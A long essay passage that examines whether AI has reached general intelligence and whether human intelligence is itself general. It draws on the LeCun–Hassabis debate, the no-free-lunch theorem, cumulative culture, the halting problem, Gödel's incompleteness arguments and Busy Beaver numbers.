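The AGI Society compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed, and found that nobody had tried Astra on many of them. For Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The tests include ten tasks suggested by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said that completing eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society also considered a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, which OpenAI announced within days of the two statements. A different, unreleased model had produced the proof, and Astra only helped to formalise and check it. The Society refused to credit one system with another's abilities. That rule is sensible, and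 comparing a single machine with the combined achievements of humanity also breaks it, because it credits the human side with the abilities of many different people.

In February 2026, before Astra existed, a group of philosophers and scientists including Eddy Keming Chen and Mikhail Belkin argued in *Nature* that the evidence was clear that AI already had human-level intelligence. They argued that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every human skill, because no individual person has either. By that standard, the language models of the time qualified. Goldfeder and colleagues cite the *Nature* article as a product of the confusion over definitions, and object that language alone is not enough for intelligence.

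Chilson and Schwitzgebel would not give a yes or no answer to whether a machine has general intelligence. Like Legg and Hutter, they tie general intelligence to achieving goals in many environments, but they see no principled way to weigh the goals and environments against one another, so equally plausible weightings can rank the same machine above or below people. They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. A ridiculous error therefore does not show that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't show that people lack it. Excelling at one kind of task also does not show that a system has general intelligence.

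The same disagreement continued with newer systems. In November, *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post on Ethan Mollick's blog One Useful Thing, defined AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. Mollick judged Fable 5.2 "almost" there. When he asked it to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year, it considered 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce a newsletter for equipment salespeople. He still found areas where it fell well behind people. In *AI #197*, the blogger thezvi thought that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but in many ways less useful. Evidently, a system could move closer to AGI on Hassabis's definition while moving away from it on the charter's.

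On 22 November Elon Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the best-known open problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports LeCun's reply that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Musk was judging machines by the hardest task one had helped with and LeCun by how quickly they could learn an ordinary skill, so both could have been right about the facts.

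### When a machine could replace the brain as the existence proof

Machines have already replaced the brain as the existence proof for many separate abilities. Deep Blue played chess at grandmaster level in 1997, and GPT-5 got full marks on the tasks that Hendrycks and colleagues list under mathematics and under reading and writing. Where machines still fall short, people remain the best evidence that a physical system can succeed, for example by learning from its own experience for decades or learning to drive in 20 hours.

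A collection of machines with one ability each would not show that a single machine could have them all. A person does show that a single system can combine a great many abilities, including some that are hard for machines. But no single person or machine has yet had every capability the human mind has ever shown, so there is no existence proof for general intelligence on the collective reading of Hassabis's definition.

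The disagreement about weights would disappear if a machine were at least as good as an ordinary adult at everything an ordinary adult can do. The machine would then score at least as high as an ordinary adult under any set of weights, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to a single scale would no longer matter. Until then, people who care more about mathematics and people who care more about driving can reasonably disagree about whether the same machine is strong AI.

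Such a machine would also be a better existence proof than the brain. Premise 3 would be unnecessary, because people would already have built one, and its builders would have a method for making another. Humans could still be the standard, just as the bar near Paris was still the standard after people made accurate copies of it.

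## Whether human intelligence is general

Ordinary adults can serve as the standard for AGI even if there are many kinds of problem they can't solve. In December 2025, LeCun and Hassabis argued publicly about how far human ability extends. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". In his view, people use the phrase to mean human-level intelligence, which is highly specialised, and our sense of being general is an illusion. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

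Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers every computable environment. Hassabis instead said that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximately Turing machines. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent in the kinds of problem it learns from. LeCun conceded that a trained brain with unlimited pens and paper is Turing-complete, but said it would be terribly inefficient at most problems. In February 2026 Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, denied confusing the two ideas and argued that people are neither universal nor general in Hassabis's sense.

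Much of the disagreement therefore arises because Hassabis describes what a person could do with unlimited time and paper, while LeCun describes what a person can do with human memory in one lifetime.

### What pens and paper add

Turing based his machine on a person calculating by fixed rules, so a person with enough paper can do whatever the machine does. People need the paper because they can hold very little in their heads. In *Human ≠ AGI*, Yampolskiy (2020) imagines a company that invites you to test its new AI. You ask it to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company explains that its AI is human-level and that most people can't do these things either. With pencil and paper, however, most adults could work out the product, 289,421, in a few minutes.

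Goldfeder and colleagues call the approximate Turing-completeness of the brain "far from an obvious fact". This is consistent with LeCun's concession, because he was referring to a brain with paper, and a brain alone has a fixed amount of memory.

Turing-completeness is also an easy standard to meet. In the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, squares on a grid switch on and off according to how many of their neighbours are on. The game is Turing-complete, but nobody thinks it is intelligent. A system that can run any program still needs somebody to supply the program, just as the man in Searle's Chinese room needs somebody to supply the rules.

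Hassabis said that a general system could *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than saying it could compute anything computable. Taken literally, the claim is false of every computer program. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of the program's prediction. The sequence is computable because the program is, yet the program gets every bit wrong, however much time and data it has. A second program could predict this sequence perfectly, but the same method produces another sequence that the second program always gets wrong. If the brain is computable, the same limit applies to a person with unlimited paper. Such sequences are contrived, though, and Hassabis could drop the word "anything" and still hold that people can learn an enormous range of things.

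LeCun's point about efficiency matters more in practice. Yampolskiy suggests checking whether a person could learn a given task in 120 years, an optimistic limit on the human lifespan. Someone who did one step of arithmetic every second for that long, without sleeping, would complete about 3.8 billion steps. An H100 chip performs that many operations in about four millionths of a second. A person with pen and paper could therefore complete a task that really needs trillions of steps only in principle.

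However, people can often avoid the steps. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a billion one at a time would take decades. Someone who notices that the first and last numbers have the same sum as the second and second-to-last can find the total in a minute. Shortcuts like this exist only where a problem has structure to exploit.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, the result that every learning or search method does equally well on average across all possible problems. David Wolpert proved a version for learning in 1996, and he and William Macready published one for search in 1997.

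A very small problem shows why it is true. Suppose each input is a string of three bits and each answer is 0 or 1. There are eight inputs, and a learner has seen the answers to five of them:

- 000, 001 and 010 have the answer 0.
- 100 and 101 have the answer 1.

In all five cases the answer is the same as the first bit. One learner, the pattern-follower, applies this rule to the three remaining inputs and predicts 0 for 011, 1 for 110 and 1 for 111. Another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite for each. The three missing answers have eight possible combinations.

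| True answers for 011, 110 and 111 | Pattern-follower's correct guesses | Contrarian's correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **Average** | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Any other learner would also average 1.5 out of 3, regardless of its cleverness or computing power, because each guess is right in exactly four of the eight rows.

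An AI couldn't escape the theorem by containing many algorithms and choosing among them, though Yampolskiy thinks it could. However it chooses, it ends up making three guesses, and those guesses average 1.5 correct across the eight rows. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, sets such theorems aside for a different reason in his LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*. He says an intelligence only needs to perform well in most environments, not all. But if all eight rows count equally, no learner does well in most of them, because every learner gets at least two answers right in exactly four.

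The theorem has little force because there is no reason to count the rows equally. Chollet, in a passage Yampolskiy quotes, points out that "every possible problem" means a uniform spread over all problems, and the tasks that matter in our universe are not spread that way. Yampolskiy also quotes the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argue that physics favours certain exceptionally simple patterns. For example, things mostly affect what is near them, and the same laws hold in different places. If all the rows were equally likely, five known answers would give no information about the other three. The past would then be no guide to the future, and animals would gain nothing from having brains that learn.

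A learner whose assumptions suit the patterns that actually occur can therefore do well on many real problems. The theorem implies that the learner needs such assumptions, as Hassabis accepted. He and LeCun disagree about how many real problems one set of assumptions can serve, which the theorem does not settle.

Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy. A system that divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none for each, so a system that concentrates on a few should beat it. This is a separate argument, since the learners in the table would do no better with unlimited energy. It also treats the tasks as unrelated, whereas a child who learns to count can use the skill for money, music and knitting without relearning it.

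### Counting functions

LeCun's argument counts possible functions and does not depend on any assumption about energy. A function with n yes-or-no inputs has 2^n possible input combinations, and its output for each can be yes or no, so there are 2^(2^n) different functions. There are 256 functions of three inputs, 65,536 of four, and about 4.3 billion of five.

In *Yann LeCun*, an earlier AI Podcast interview with Lex Fridman, LeCun applies this to eyesight. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. If each fibre is simply on or off, recognising a pattern means computing a yes-or-no function of a million inputs. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs and therefore 2^(2^1,000,000) such functions. LeCun gives the first figure as the number of functions, but the correct figure makes his point stronger. Describing a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, at 32 bits for each, takes 3.2 ×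 10¹⁵ bits, so such brains could compute at most 2^(3.2 × 10¹⁵) of these functions, a negligible fraction of the total. LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

Almost none of the functions the brain can't compute are problems that anyone could have. Almost all of them have no description much shorter than a complete table of their answers. For a million binary inputs, that table would have about 10^301,030 entries, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Nobody could state such a problem, need the solution or check it. Every machine is limited in the same way, and even a computer with a billion times the brain's memory could compute only a negligible fraction of all possible functions. If this limit were enough to make people specialised, the word would apply to every machine too and would no longer distinguish a person from a chess program.

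LeCun answers the first point by saying that people seem general to themselves because they cannot imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. His example is a container of gas. We can know its pressure and temperature, but these are a tiny part of the information about every molecule's position and motion. The molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that we cannot perceive, and we would just call it heat.

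Listing the problems people know about can't refute the claim that there may be patterns they can't find. However, people have discovered many things they can't perceive, such as radio waves and X-rays, by building instruments and reasoning about the readings, so the fact that people can't perceive a pattern doesn't by itself show that they can't find it.

LeCun's thought experiment about a scrambled optic nerve is better evidence of specialisation. In it, a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that permanently shuffles the million fibres. All the information still reaches the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene arrive at distant places in the visual cortex. Neurons there connect mainly to their neighbours, so LeCun is sure the child would never learn to see as well as other people.

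Nobody has done the experiment, but his prediction is plausible. Unlike the absurd functions from the count, the shuffling could be described in a file of about two and a half megabytes. Some artificial neural networks connect every unit in their first layer to every input, and they learn just as well from scrambled pictures as from intact ones. These networks can therefore handle a modest problem that the human visual cortex probably can't.

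A scientist with recordings from the nerve could still use a computer to reconstruct most of the fibres' original arrangement. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so the fibres that carry them tend to be active together. A person can therefore sometimes work around the limits of their specialised visual cortex.

### Bad at chess, good at inventing it

LeCun's other main example is chess, which he says people "suck" at because they have too little memory to search many lines of play. Goldfeder and colleagues extend this to Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best player in history. They argue that he is good only in comparison with other people, since the best programs beat him easily and writing such a program is no longer difficult. But the programs can also be judged only by comparison, because nobody has worked out perfect play in chess or knows how far the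 best programs fall short of it.

Hassabis replied that it is amazing that people invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. He admitted that Carlsen's play might not be optimal, because Carlsen has a finite memory and limited time for each move.

Chess is the weakest of these examples because its inventors could choose rules that suited human players, and later players changed the rules when they wanted a faster game. A game that people could not follow would have died out. Science and aeroplanes are stronger evidence of generality because nobody chose the laws of physics to suit human minds.

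Chess programs are good evidence too. The engineers who wrote Deep Blue could not have beaten the world champion themselves, but their program did. In February 2026 LeCun told a conference in Delhi that people are terrible at many things computers excel at. His examples, according to Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, were route planning, chess and solving equations. But people wrote the programs that do all three. People are bad at chess if the task is to choose good moves in their heads, but they have done well if they can use any available means. Getting there took many engineers and about fifty years.

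Human ability is uneven. Moravec compared it to a landscape, in a passage that Yampolskiy quotes. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands, theorem proving and chess are foothills, and movement, hand–eye coordination and social life are high peaks. Computers are like rising water that covers the lowlands first. Evolution shaped the mind for some tasks much more than for others. People find walking easy and algebra hard because walking mattered to their ancestors' survival, not because it is the simpler problem. But people can do at least a little arithmetic and algebra, so ability can be broad even when it is uneven.

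### Learning whatever another agent can learn

Yampolskiy claims to prove that humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He then lists things that programs had learned and unaided people apparently can't:

- Estimate what someone's face looks like from a recording of their voice.
- Recover a password from the sound of typing.
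- Tell a person's sex and whether they smoke from a picture of the retina.

If no human could learn to do these things, humans are not general by his definition. He allows that people may be general within a limited range, and that the range might even be infinite. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, but they exclude every odd number.

The conclusion follows, but Yampolskiy's definition is so demanding that no computer program meets it either. A computable learner can never learn its contrarian sequence, described above, but another program can. For any program to qualify as general, Yampolskiy would have to restrict what it has to learn. He partly does so elsewhere, describing AGI as able to acquire any "efficiently learnable capability". But he does not show that a single agent could acquire every such capability, and programs can learn efficiently only by assuming that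 some patterns are more likely than others.

He also concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing, because anything that could learn everything learnable would far exceed people. This is true of AGI as he defines it, but not of strong AI, which only has to equal a human.

### The case for specialisation

Goldfeder and colleagues give biological reasons to expect minds to be specialised. Organisms that get better at one way of life often get worse at another. They cite research on plant-eating insects, according to which a generalist has traits for several environments but never the best combination for any of them. They think competition between companies rewards specialists in the same way.

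Similar trade-offs appear in machine learning. Training one model on several tasks can help if the tasks have something in common, but it can also make the model worse at each of them, which researchers call negative transfer. Some large language models reduce the problem by sending each piece of text to only a few of their internal parts, known as experts. Goldfeder and colleagues also mention AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which greatly improved on earlier methods by concentrating on one task. LeCun and Manyika (2026) observe the same about protein models but mention a hope that future models will make a wider range of predictions.

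Armstrong gives a toy example in which specialised intelligences are more powerful than a general one. Each intelligence has three abilities, social, spatial and scientific, and its power is the product of its scores for them. Three designs take equal effort to build. The first scores 10 on everything, for a power of 1,000. The second scores 20, 20 and 5, for 2,000, and the third scores 100, 5 and 5, for 2,500. The most specialised design is the most powerful, even though multiplying the scores penalises weaknesses. Combining two specialists might not help. If a social specialist and a spatial specialist interfere with each other, the combination might score only 21, 21 and 5, for a power of 2,205, less than the 2,500 each had alone.

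Armstrong invented these numbers to show that such a world could exist, and he still believed general intelligence was possible. The computer engineer Wei Dai gave a reason to doubt that we live in such a world. He argued that if specialised intelligence were generally better, evolution should have filled every niche with species that specialise in it. Instead, one species learned to do hundreds of specialised jobs, such as chemical engineering and programming, before evolution produced a specialist in any of them. Armstrong replied that evolution is not a very good guide here, and that most animal intelligence is extremely specialised.

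A specialist's advantage also depends on knowing the task in advance. A species that always faced the same problems could manage with little ability to learn. But people move between climates, invent new tools and compete with rivals who do the same, so a fixed set of skills would soon be inadequate. Even if every task has some specialist who does it better, a learner may do better over a lifetime of unpredicted tasks.

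Goldfeder and colleagues recommend specialised systems. If those systems could together handle as many kinds of problem as a person can, the combination would be general in the ordinary sense, even if each part were specialised. The dispute would then be about how a general intelligence works internally.

### A bundle of parts or a general core

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared humans with bees and beavers. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can learn to build what the other builds, while a human can learn to build both by watching them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky left open whether human intelligence is truly general, and claimed only that it applies to far more than the intelligence of other animals does.

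Thane Ruthenis, an AI safety researcher, goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*. He holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. He says he shares Yudkowsky's pessimism about controlling advanced AI but isn't speaking for Yudkowsky.

Ruthenis believes general intelligence is like Turing-completeness, which a system either has or lacks, and a system that falls just short is far less capable. He also compares it to probability, whose ordinary rules follow from a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning, so there may be only one correct way to do some kinds of thinking. On his account, people can imagine and model any mathematical object. They simplify complicated things by treating them as wholes, as when a chess player sees a long series of moves as one strategy, and they can write down anything too large to remember.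 He concludes that the remaining limits are only quantitative.

Ruthenis's analogies show that some abilities are all-or-nothing, but not that general intelligence is one of them. He also says that people differ in how well and how often they use the general part of their minds, and that a system with a weak version of it would look much like a system without it from the outside. These two claims make his view hard to test.

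Mathematics in four dimensions is a better test of whether people have such a core. Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, says people are effectively unable to handle four or more dimensions. People can't picture them, probably because our ancestors lived in three, but mathematicians routinely prove theorems about spaces with four, ten or infinitely many dimensions by using symbols instead of pictures. They can reason about things the brain has no special equipment for, though much more slowly than they recognise a face.

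Armstrong doubts that human intelligence is general. He calls the term "general intelligence" a misnomer when psychologists use it for g, which he thinks reflects separate parts of the mind that happen to vary together. As evidence, he notes that a good mathematician does not use mathematics to understand other people. He also says that people would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen Turing machine would do. Wei Dai answered that nothing with limited computing power could predict this either, so the example doesn't show that people are less general than anything else that could exist.

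The psychologist Steven Pinker makes a related case in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, a 2022 exchange on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog. Pinker compares g to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with better engines may also tend to have better sound systems, but this correlation doesn't explain how an engine works. He also likens the concept of "superintelligence" to that of "superpower". People have built machines that fly and machines that produce X-rays, but with different technologies, and no single quality gave Superman all his abilities.

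Aaronson answers by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who is told about a device for talking to friends, playing music, reading books, keeping a calendar and ordering food. The sceptic asks why anyone would expect one device to do such different things. The question would have been sensible then, but computers turned out to be able to do all of these things.

The computer shows that very different abilities can depend on one mechanism, but it doesn't show that the mind works that way. It also gives some support to Pinker, because a computer needs a separate program for each job. As a compromise, a commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that people might have a general ability to acquire a specialised skill for each subject, but that it might work well only for subjects that fit the kinds of thinking the brain already does.

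Reading supports the compromise. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently few people could read, so natural selection can't have had time to produce a part of the brain for reading. Brain scans show that children instead learn to read by using a region of the visual cortex that previously responded to other things. It is nearly the same region in everyone, whatever script they read, which suggests that the brain can take on new tasks but is limited in how it can rearrange itself.

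### Individuals and cultures

No individual could have invented writing, chess and the Boeing 747. Armstrong says that people with computers or in organisations are closer to general intelligence than individuals alone, although institutions have blind spots of their own. Human brains have been about their modern size for hundreds of thousands of years, and for most of that time people were hunter-gatherers. Their way of life changed as they became able to learn more from one another.

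In cumulative culture, each generation learns what the last one knew and adds to it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello compares this to a ratchet because the knowledge is seldom lost. In 2007 Esther Herrmann, Tomasello and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantity and cause. Their biggest advantage was on social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone use it, where they did about twice as well as either kind of ape.

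Cultures can improve things that nobody in them understands. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, volunteers adjusted weights on the spokes of a wheel to make it roll faster down a track. They worked in chains, with each person seeing the last settings the previous person had tried. The wheels became faster along the chains, but later volunteers understood no better than earlier ones why some settings worked.

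An individual may be able to do very little without the right culture. In 1861, for example, the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran out of supplies in the Australian desert and died there, although the Yandruwandha people lived nearby and knew how to find and prepare food. John King, a member of their party, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. Burke and Wills had normal human brains, but they lacked knowledge that had taken other people many generations to acquire.

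The individual brain still matters. Chimpanzees raised in human homes were surrounded by human culture but did not learn to read or do algebra. Mathematics also requires individuals to understand what they learn, since a student who only copies the symbols cannot prove anything new. But nobody has observed a brain that developed human abilities without other people to learn from. The most reasonable conclusion is that individual people have an unusually wide ability to learn, and that most of what they can do with it comes from their culture.

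### How much generality the argument needs

The argument from human existence requires only as much generality as people have, so it still works if human intelligence is specialised. LeCun would accept this. He told Fridman that "human-level intelligence" is a good name for the goal, and he has founded a company to pursue it.

Hassabis and his opponents also want much the same thing from an intelligent machine. At the Delhi conference he called adaptability the hallmark of true intelligence. In May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, he said intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that people can quickly learn a wide range of incredible things, which is most of what others mean when they call humans general.

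How general human intelligence is affects how strong a conclusion it supports about machines. If Ruthenis is right that people have a general core, a machine that had one could in principle work on any problem, and human beings would be evidence that such machines are possible. If people instead have a wide but limited ability to learn, their existence shows only that a machine could cover the same range. Machines might be able to cover more, but the evidence for that would have to come from elsewhere.

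The structure of the mind also affects how hard strong AI would be to build. If human intelligence has a single core, engineers might be able to discover it once and then improve it. If it is a large collection of specialised parts, strong AI would be just as possible, since brains would still be an example of such a system, but engineers might have to reproduce the parts one at a time or find a way to make a machine learn them. And if much of human ability comes from culture, a machine with a brain's capacity to learn would also need that culture to learn from, a great deal of which people have already written down.

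## Limits that logic and computation set on human problem-solving

Hassabis's claim that a general system can learn anything computable does not cover some well-defined problems that no program can solve in every case. Mathematicians have known examples since 1936. If human thinking is computable, people have no complete method for these problems either.

### The halting problem

Some programs stop and others run forever. A program that prints the numbers from 1 to 100 stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number never does. It is harder to tell whether a program stops if it checks the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on until it finds one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that there is no such number. Anyone who could tell whether this program stops would know whether the conjecture is true.

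The halting problem is to find one method that gives the right answer for every program and every input. Running the program and waiting isn't enough, because a program that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow. The usual proof that no program can solve the problem has four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program, Checker, that solves it. Given the text of any program and an input, Checker always finishes, and it correctly prints either "stops" or "runs forever".
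2. Use Checker to write another program, Spoiler. Given the text of a program P, Spoiler uses Checker to find out what P does when its input is its own text.
3. If Checker prints "stops", Spoiler goes into an endless loop. If Checker prints "runs forever", Spoiler stops.
4. Now give Spoiler its own text. If Checker prints "stops", Spoiler runs forever, and if Checker prints "runs forever", Spoiler stops. Checker is wrong either way, so no such program can exist.

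The proof shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it stops or runs forever. It does not identify a particular program whose behaviour nobody could ever work out. For any single program, one of those two answers is right, and a trivial program could print it.

Suppose a mathematician's answers to such questions come from a computable process. Then some program gives the same answers, and that program has a Spoiler. When asked about that Spoiler, she must either answer wrongly or never answer. If she never answers wrongly, the program never produces the answer the Spoiler needs, so the Spoiler runs forever. A colleague might be able to see this, but if the mathematician gave that answer, it would be false. There would also be a Spoiler for all of humanity working together with its libraries and computers, if that whole process is computable.

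### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

The halting problem is closely related to a discovery Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules precise enough for a program to check any proof. The standard one for whole numbers is Peano Arithmetic (PA). A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser later strengthened it, states that for every consistent formal system that includes a modest amount of arithmetic, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor refute. The theorem does not cover all of mathematics. Euclidean geometry, for example, has a complete set of axioms (Koellner, 2018, *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*).

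If Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, some program runs forever without PA being able to prove that it does. This follows from the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. No algorithm can solve it. If PA could prove of every program that runs forever that it does, we could solve the halting problem by running a program while listing all the proofs in PA, until either the program stopped or a proof appeared that it never would. We could trust such a proof because, if the program did stop, its run could be verified step by step in PA, and a consistent PA could not also prove that it never stops.

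By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, but a stronger system can often prove it. Second-order arithmetic, which also deals with sets of numbers, proves that PA is consistent. Third-order arithmetic does the same for second-order arithmetic, and the series continues in this way. So humans may still be able to settle a statement that one system cannot.

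### Gödel's disjunction

In his Gibbs Lecture at Brown University on 26 December 1951, Gödel asked what this implies about the mind. He concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are problems about equations in whole numbers that no human proof could settle. He added that both might be true.

The argument concerns an idealised mathematician who never dies, runs out of paper or makes a mistake. Suppose a machine could print exactly the statements she could prove. The machine then corresponds to a formal system, which is consistent because everything she proves is true. By the incompleteness theorem, there is a truth of arithmetic that the machine never prints. She can't prove this truth, and she can't refute it because she proves only truths. So if her mind is equivalent to a machine, at least one problem in arithmetic is absolutely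 unsolvable for her.

The idealisation is essential, because what a real person proves in a finite lifetime is trivially computable.

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no mathematical problem is beyond it, but he thought he had proved only that the mind surpasses every machine or some mathematical problems are beyond it, or both. He thought either possibility counted against materialism. The brain appeared to him to be a finite machine, so a mind that surpassed every machine could not be just a brain. If some problems were unsolvable, mathematics would contain facts that people had not put there, because he believed a creator must know everything about what he has created.

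The disjunction implies that a strong version of premise 1 would undermine the argument from human existence. If people could in principle solve every mathematical problem, no Turing machine could match them. Human minds would then be no evidence that a computer could be a strong AI, although engineers might still build a device around whatever non-computable process the brain used. Someone who thinks that people are machines can keep the argument, but must accept that some mathematical problems are beyond people. This doesn't count against strong AI, because a machine with the same limits would still equal us.

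Opponents of strong AI therefore have to show that people don't have limits of this kind, which every machine has. Turing made this reply in 1950, and two later writers tried to answer it.

### Lucas and Penrose

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), Lucas argued that no machine could be equivalent to his mind. Given any consistent machine that can do arithmetic, he could use Gödel's method to write down a statement, called the machine's Gödel sentence, that the machine cannot prove but that he could see was true. If someone added that sentence to the machine as an axiom, the new machine would have its own Gödel sentence, and he could do the same again. Penrose defended a version of this argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

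Hilary Putnam had already answered a similar argument in 1960. A person can prove only that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove that too. To do better, the person must also know that the machine is consistent, but a machine equivalent to a whole human mind might be far too complicated for anyone to tell whether it is consistent. Even experts can misjudge whether a short list of axioms is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell pointed out a contradiction in it.

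Koellner illustrates how hard it can be to know that a system is consistent with the example of PA plus the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom. This system is consistent only if the hypothesis is true, so in 2018 nobody knew whether the system was consistent. The same applies to Goldbach's conjecture. If it is false, some even number is a counterexample, and PA can prove this by checking a finite number of sums, so adding the conjecture as an axiom would produce a contradiction. If it is true, adding it keeps the system consistent. Recognising consistency in every case would thus amount to solving the halting problem, and Lucas can't assume that people can do this, because it is what he is trying to prove.

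Lucas replied that anyone who offers a machine as a model of his mind must affirm that it is consistent, since an inconsistent machine would prove every statement, including that 2 + 2 = 5. But someone can think that minds are machines without offering a particular machine as a model. Paul Benacerraf suggested in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose gave a new argument that doesn't require anyone to inspect a machine. A mathematician who knows that her methods of proof lead only to truths supposes that she is a certain machine, F. If so, F proves only truths, and so does a larger system made by adding to F the statement that she is F. She can therefore see that the larger system's Gödel sentence is true. But the larger system proves everything she can prove on this supposition, so it would have to prove its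 own Gödel sentence, which is impossible. She concludes that she is not F, whatever machine F is.

Chalmers replied in 1995 that Penrose's argument wrongly assumes she knows her own methods are sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even if she isn't a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, examines the argument in DTK, a formal system in which the word "true" can apply to statements that themselves contain it. Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK, but Koellner concludes that Penrose's argument fails there.

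### What can be proved about minds and machines

For the earlier arguments, Koellner uses a simpler system called EAT, which combines PA with rules for truth and for what an idealised human mind can prove. This mind knows every truth of pure logic, although most of them have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. It knows only truths, it knows whatever follows logically from what it knows, and if it knows something, it knows that it does. Koellner grants all this to help Lucas and Penrose, because their case is weak if even such a powerful mind might be a machine.

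In the 1980s, William Reinhardt proved that Gödel's disjunction is a theorem of EAT. He and Timothy Carlson also showed which claims about machines are compatible with it.

| Claim | Compatible with EAT? |
|---|---|
| Some Turing machine proves exactly what the idealised mind proves. | Yes (Reinhardt) |
| The idealised mind knows that some Turing machine does this. | Yes (Carlson) |
| There is a particular Turing machine that the idealised mind knows to do this. | No (Reinhardt) |

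An idealised mind could know that it was equivalent to some machine without ever knowing which one, just as a detective can know that somebody in the house is the murderer without knowing who. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had proved that the mind isn't a machine had proved only that it can't know which machine it is.

The incompleteness theorems therefore do not refute premise 3, even when "machine" means an ordinary computer. Engineers could still build a machine that matched the idealised mind exactly, but no human could prove both that it did so and that everything the machine proved was true.

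Avron (2020) disputes the claim that experts agree about the disjunction, and names George Boolos, Solomon Feferman and Timothy Williamson among its critics. He also argues that the many versions of its two parts in the literature are not equivalent. Gödel himself believed that people can solve every problem in arithmetic. Wrigley (2022) argues in *Gödel’s Disjunctive Argument* that this belief presupposes an ability to recognise recursive ordinals, which are roughly the infinite orderings that a program can describe. People who move from one formal system to a stronger one need this ability to know how far they can safely go. Koellner is also sceptical of the terms of the debate, because it is unclear what a mind with no limits on its time or memory has to do with ours.

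### The Busy Beaver numbers

The Busy Beaver numbers, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962, are a more concrete example of these limits. They are defined using Turing machines that have n states, use only the symbols 0 and 1, and start on a tape filled with 0s. Some of these machines run forever. The nth Busy Beaver number, S(n), is the number of steps taken by the longest-running machine of those that eventually stop.

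There are only finitely many machines with n states, so S(n) is always a definite number, but no program can calculate it for every n. Such a program would solve the halting problem for machines that start on a blank tape, which is as unsolvable as the general problem. To find out whether a machine with n states stops, one would only have to run it for S(n) steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. For example, one 25-state machine looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, so anyone who knew S(25) could in principle settle the conjecture by running it for that many steps.

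The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. The fifth is 47,176,870 (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*). Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that stops after that many steps, but nobody could rule out another five-state machine that ran longer before stopping. In 2022 Tristan Stérin started an online project to settle the question. Most contributors had no academic post, and some remained anonymous.

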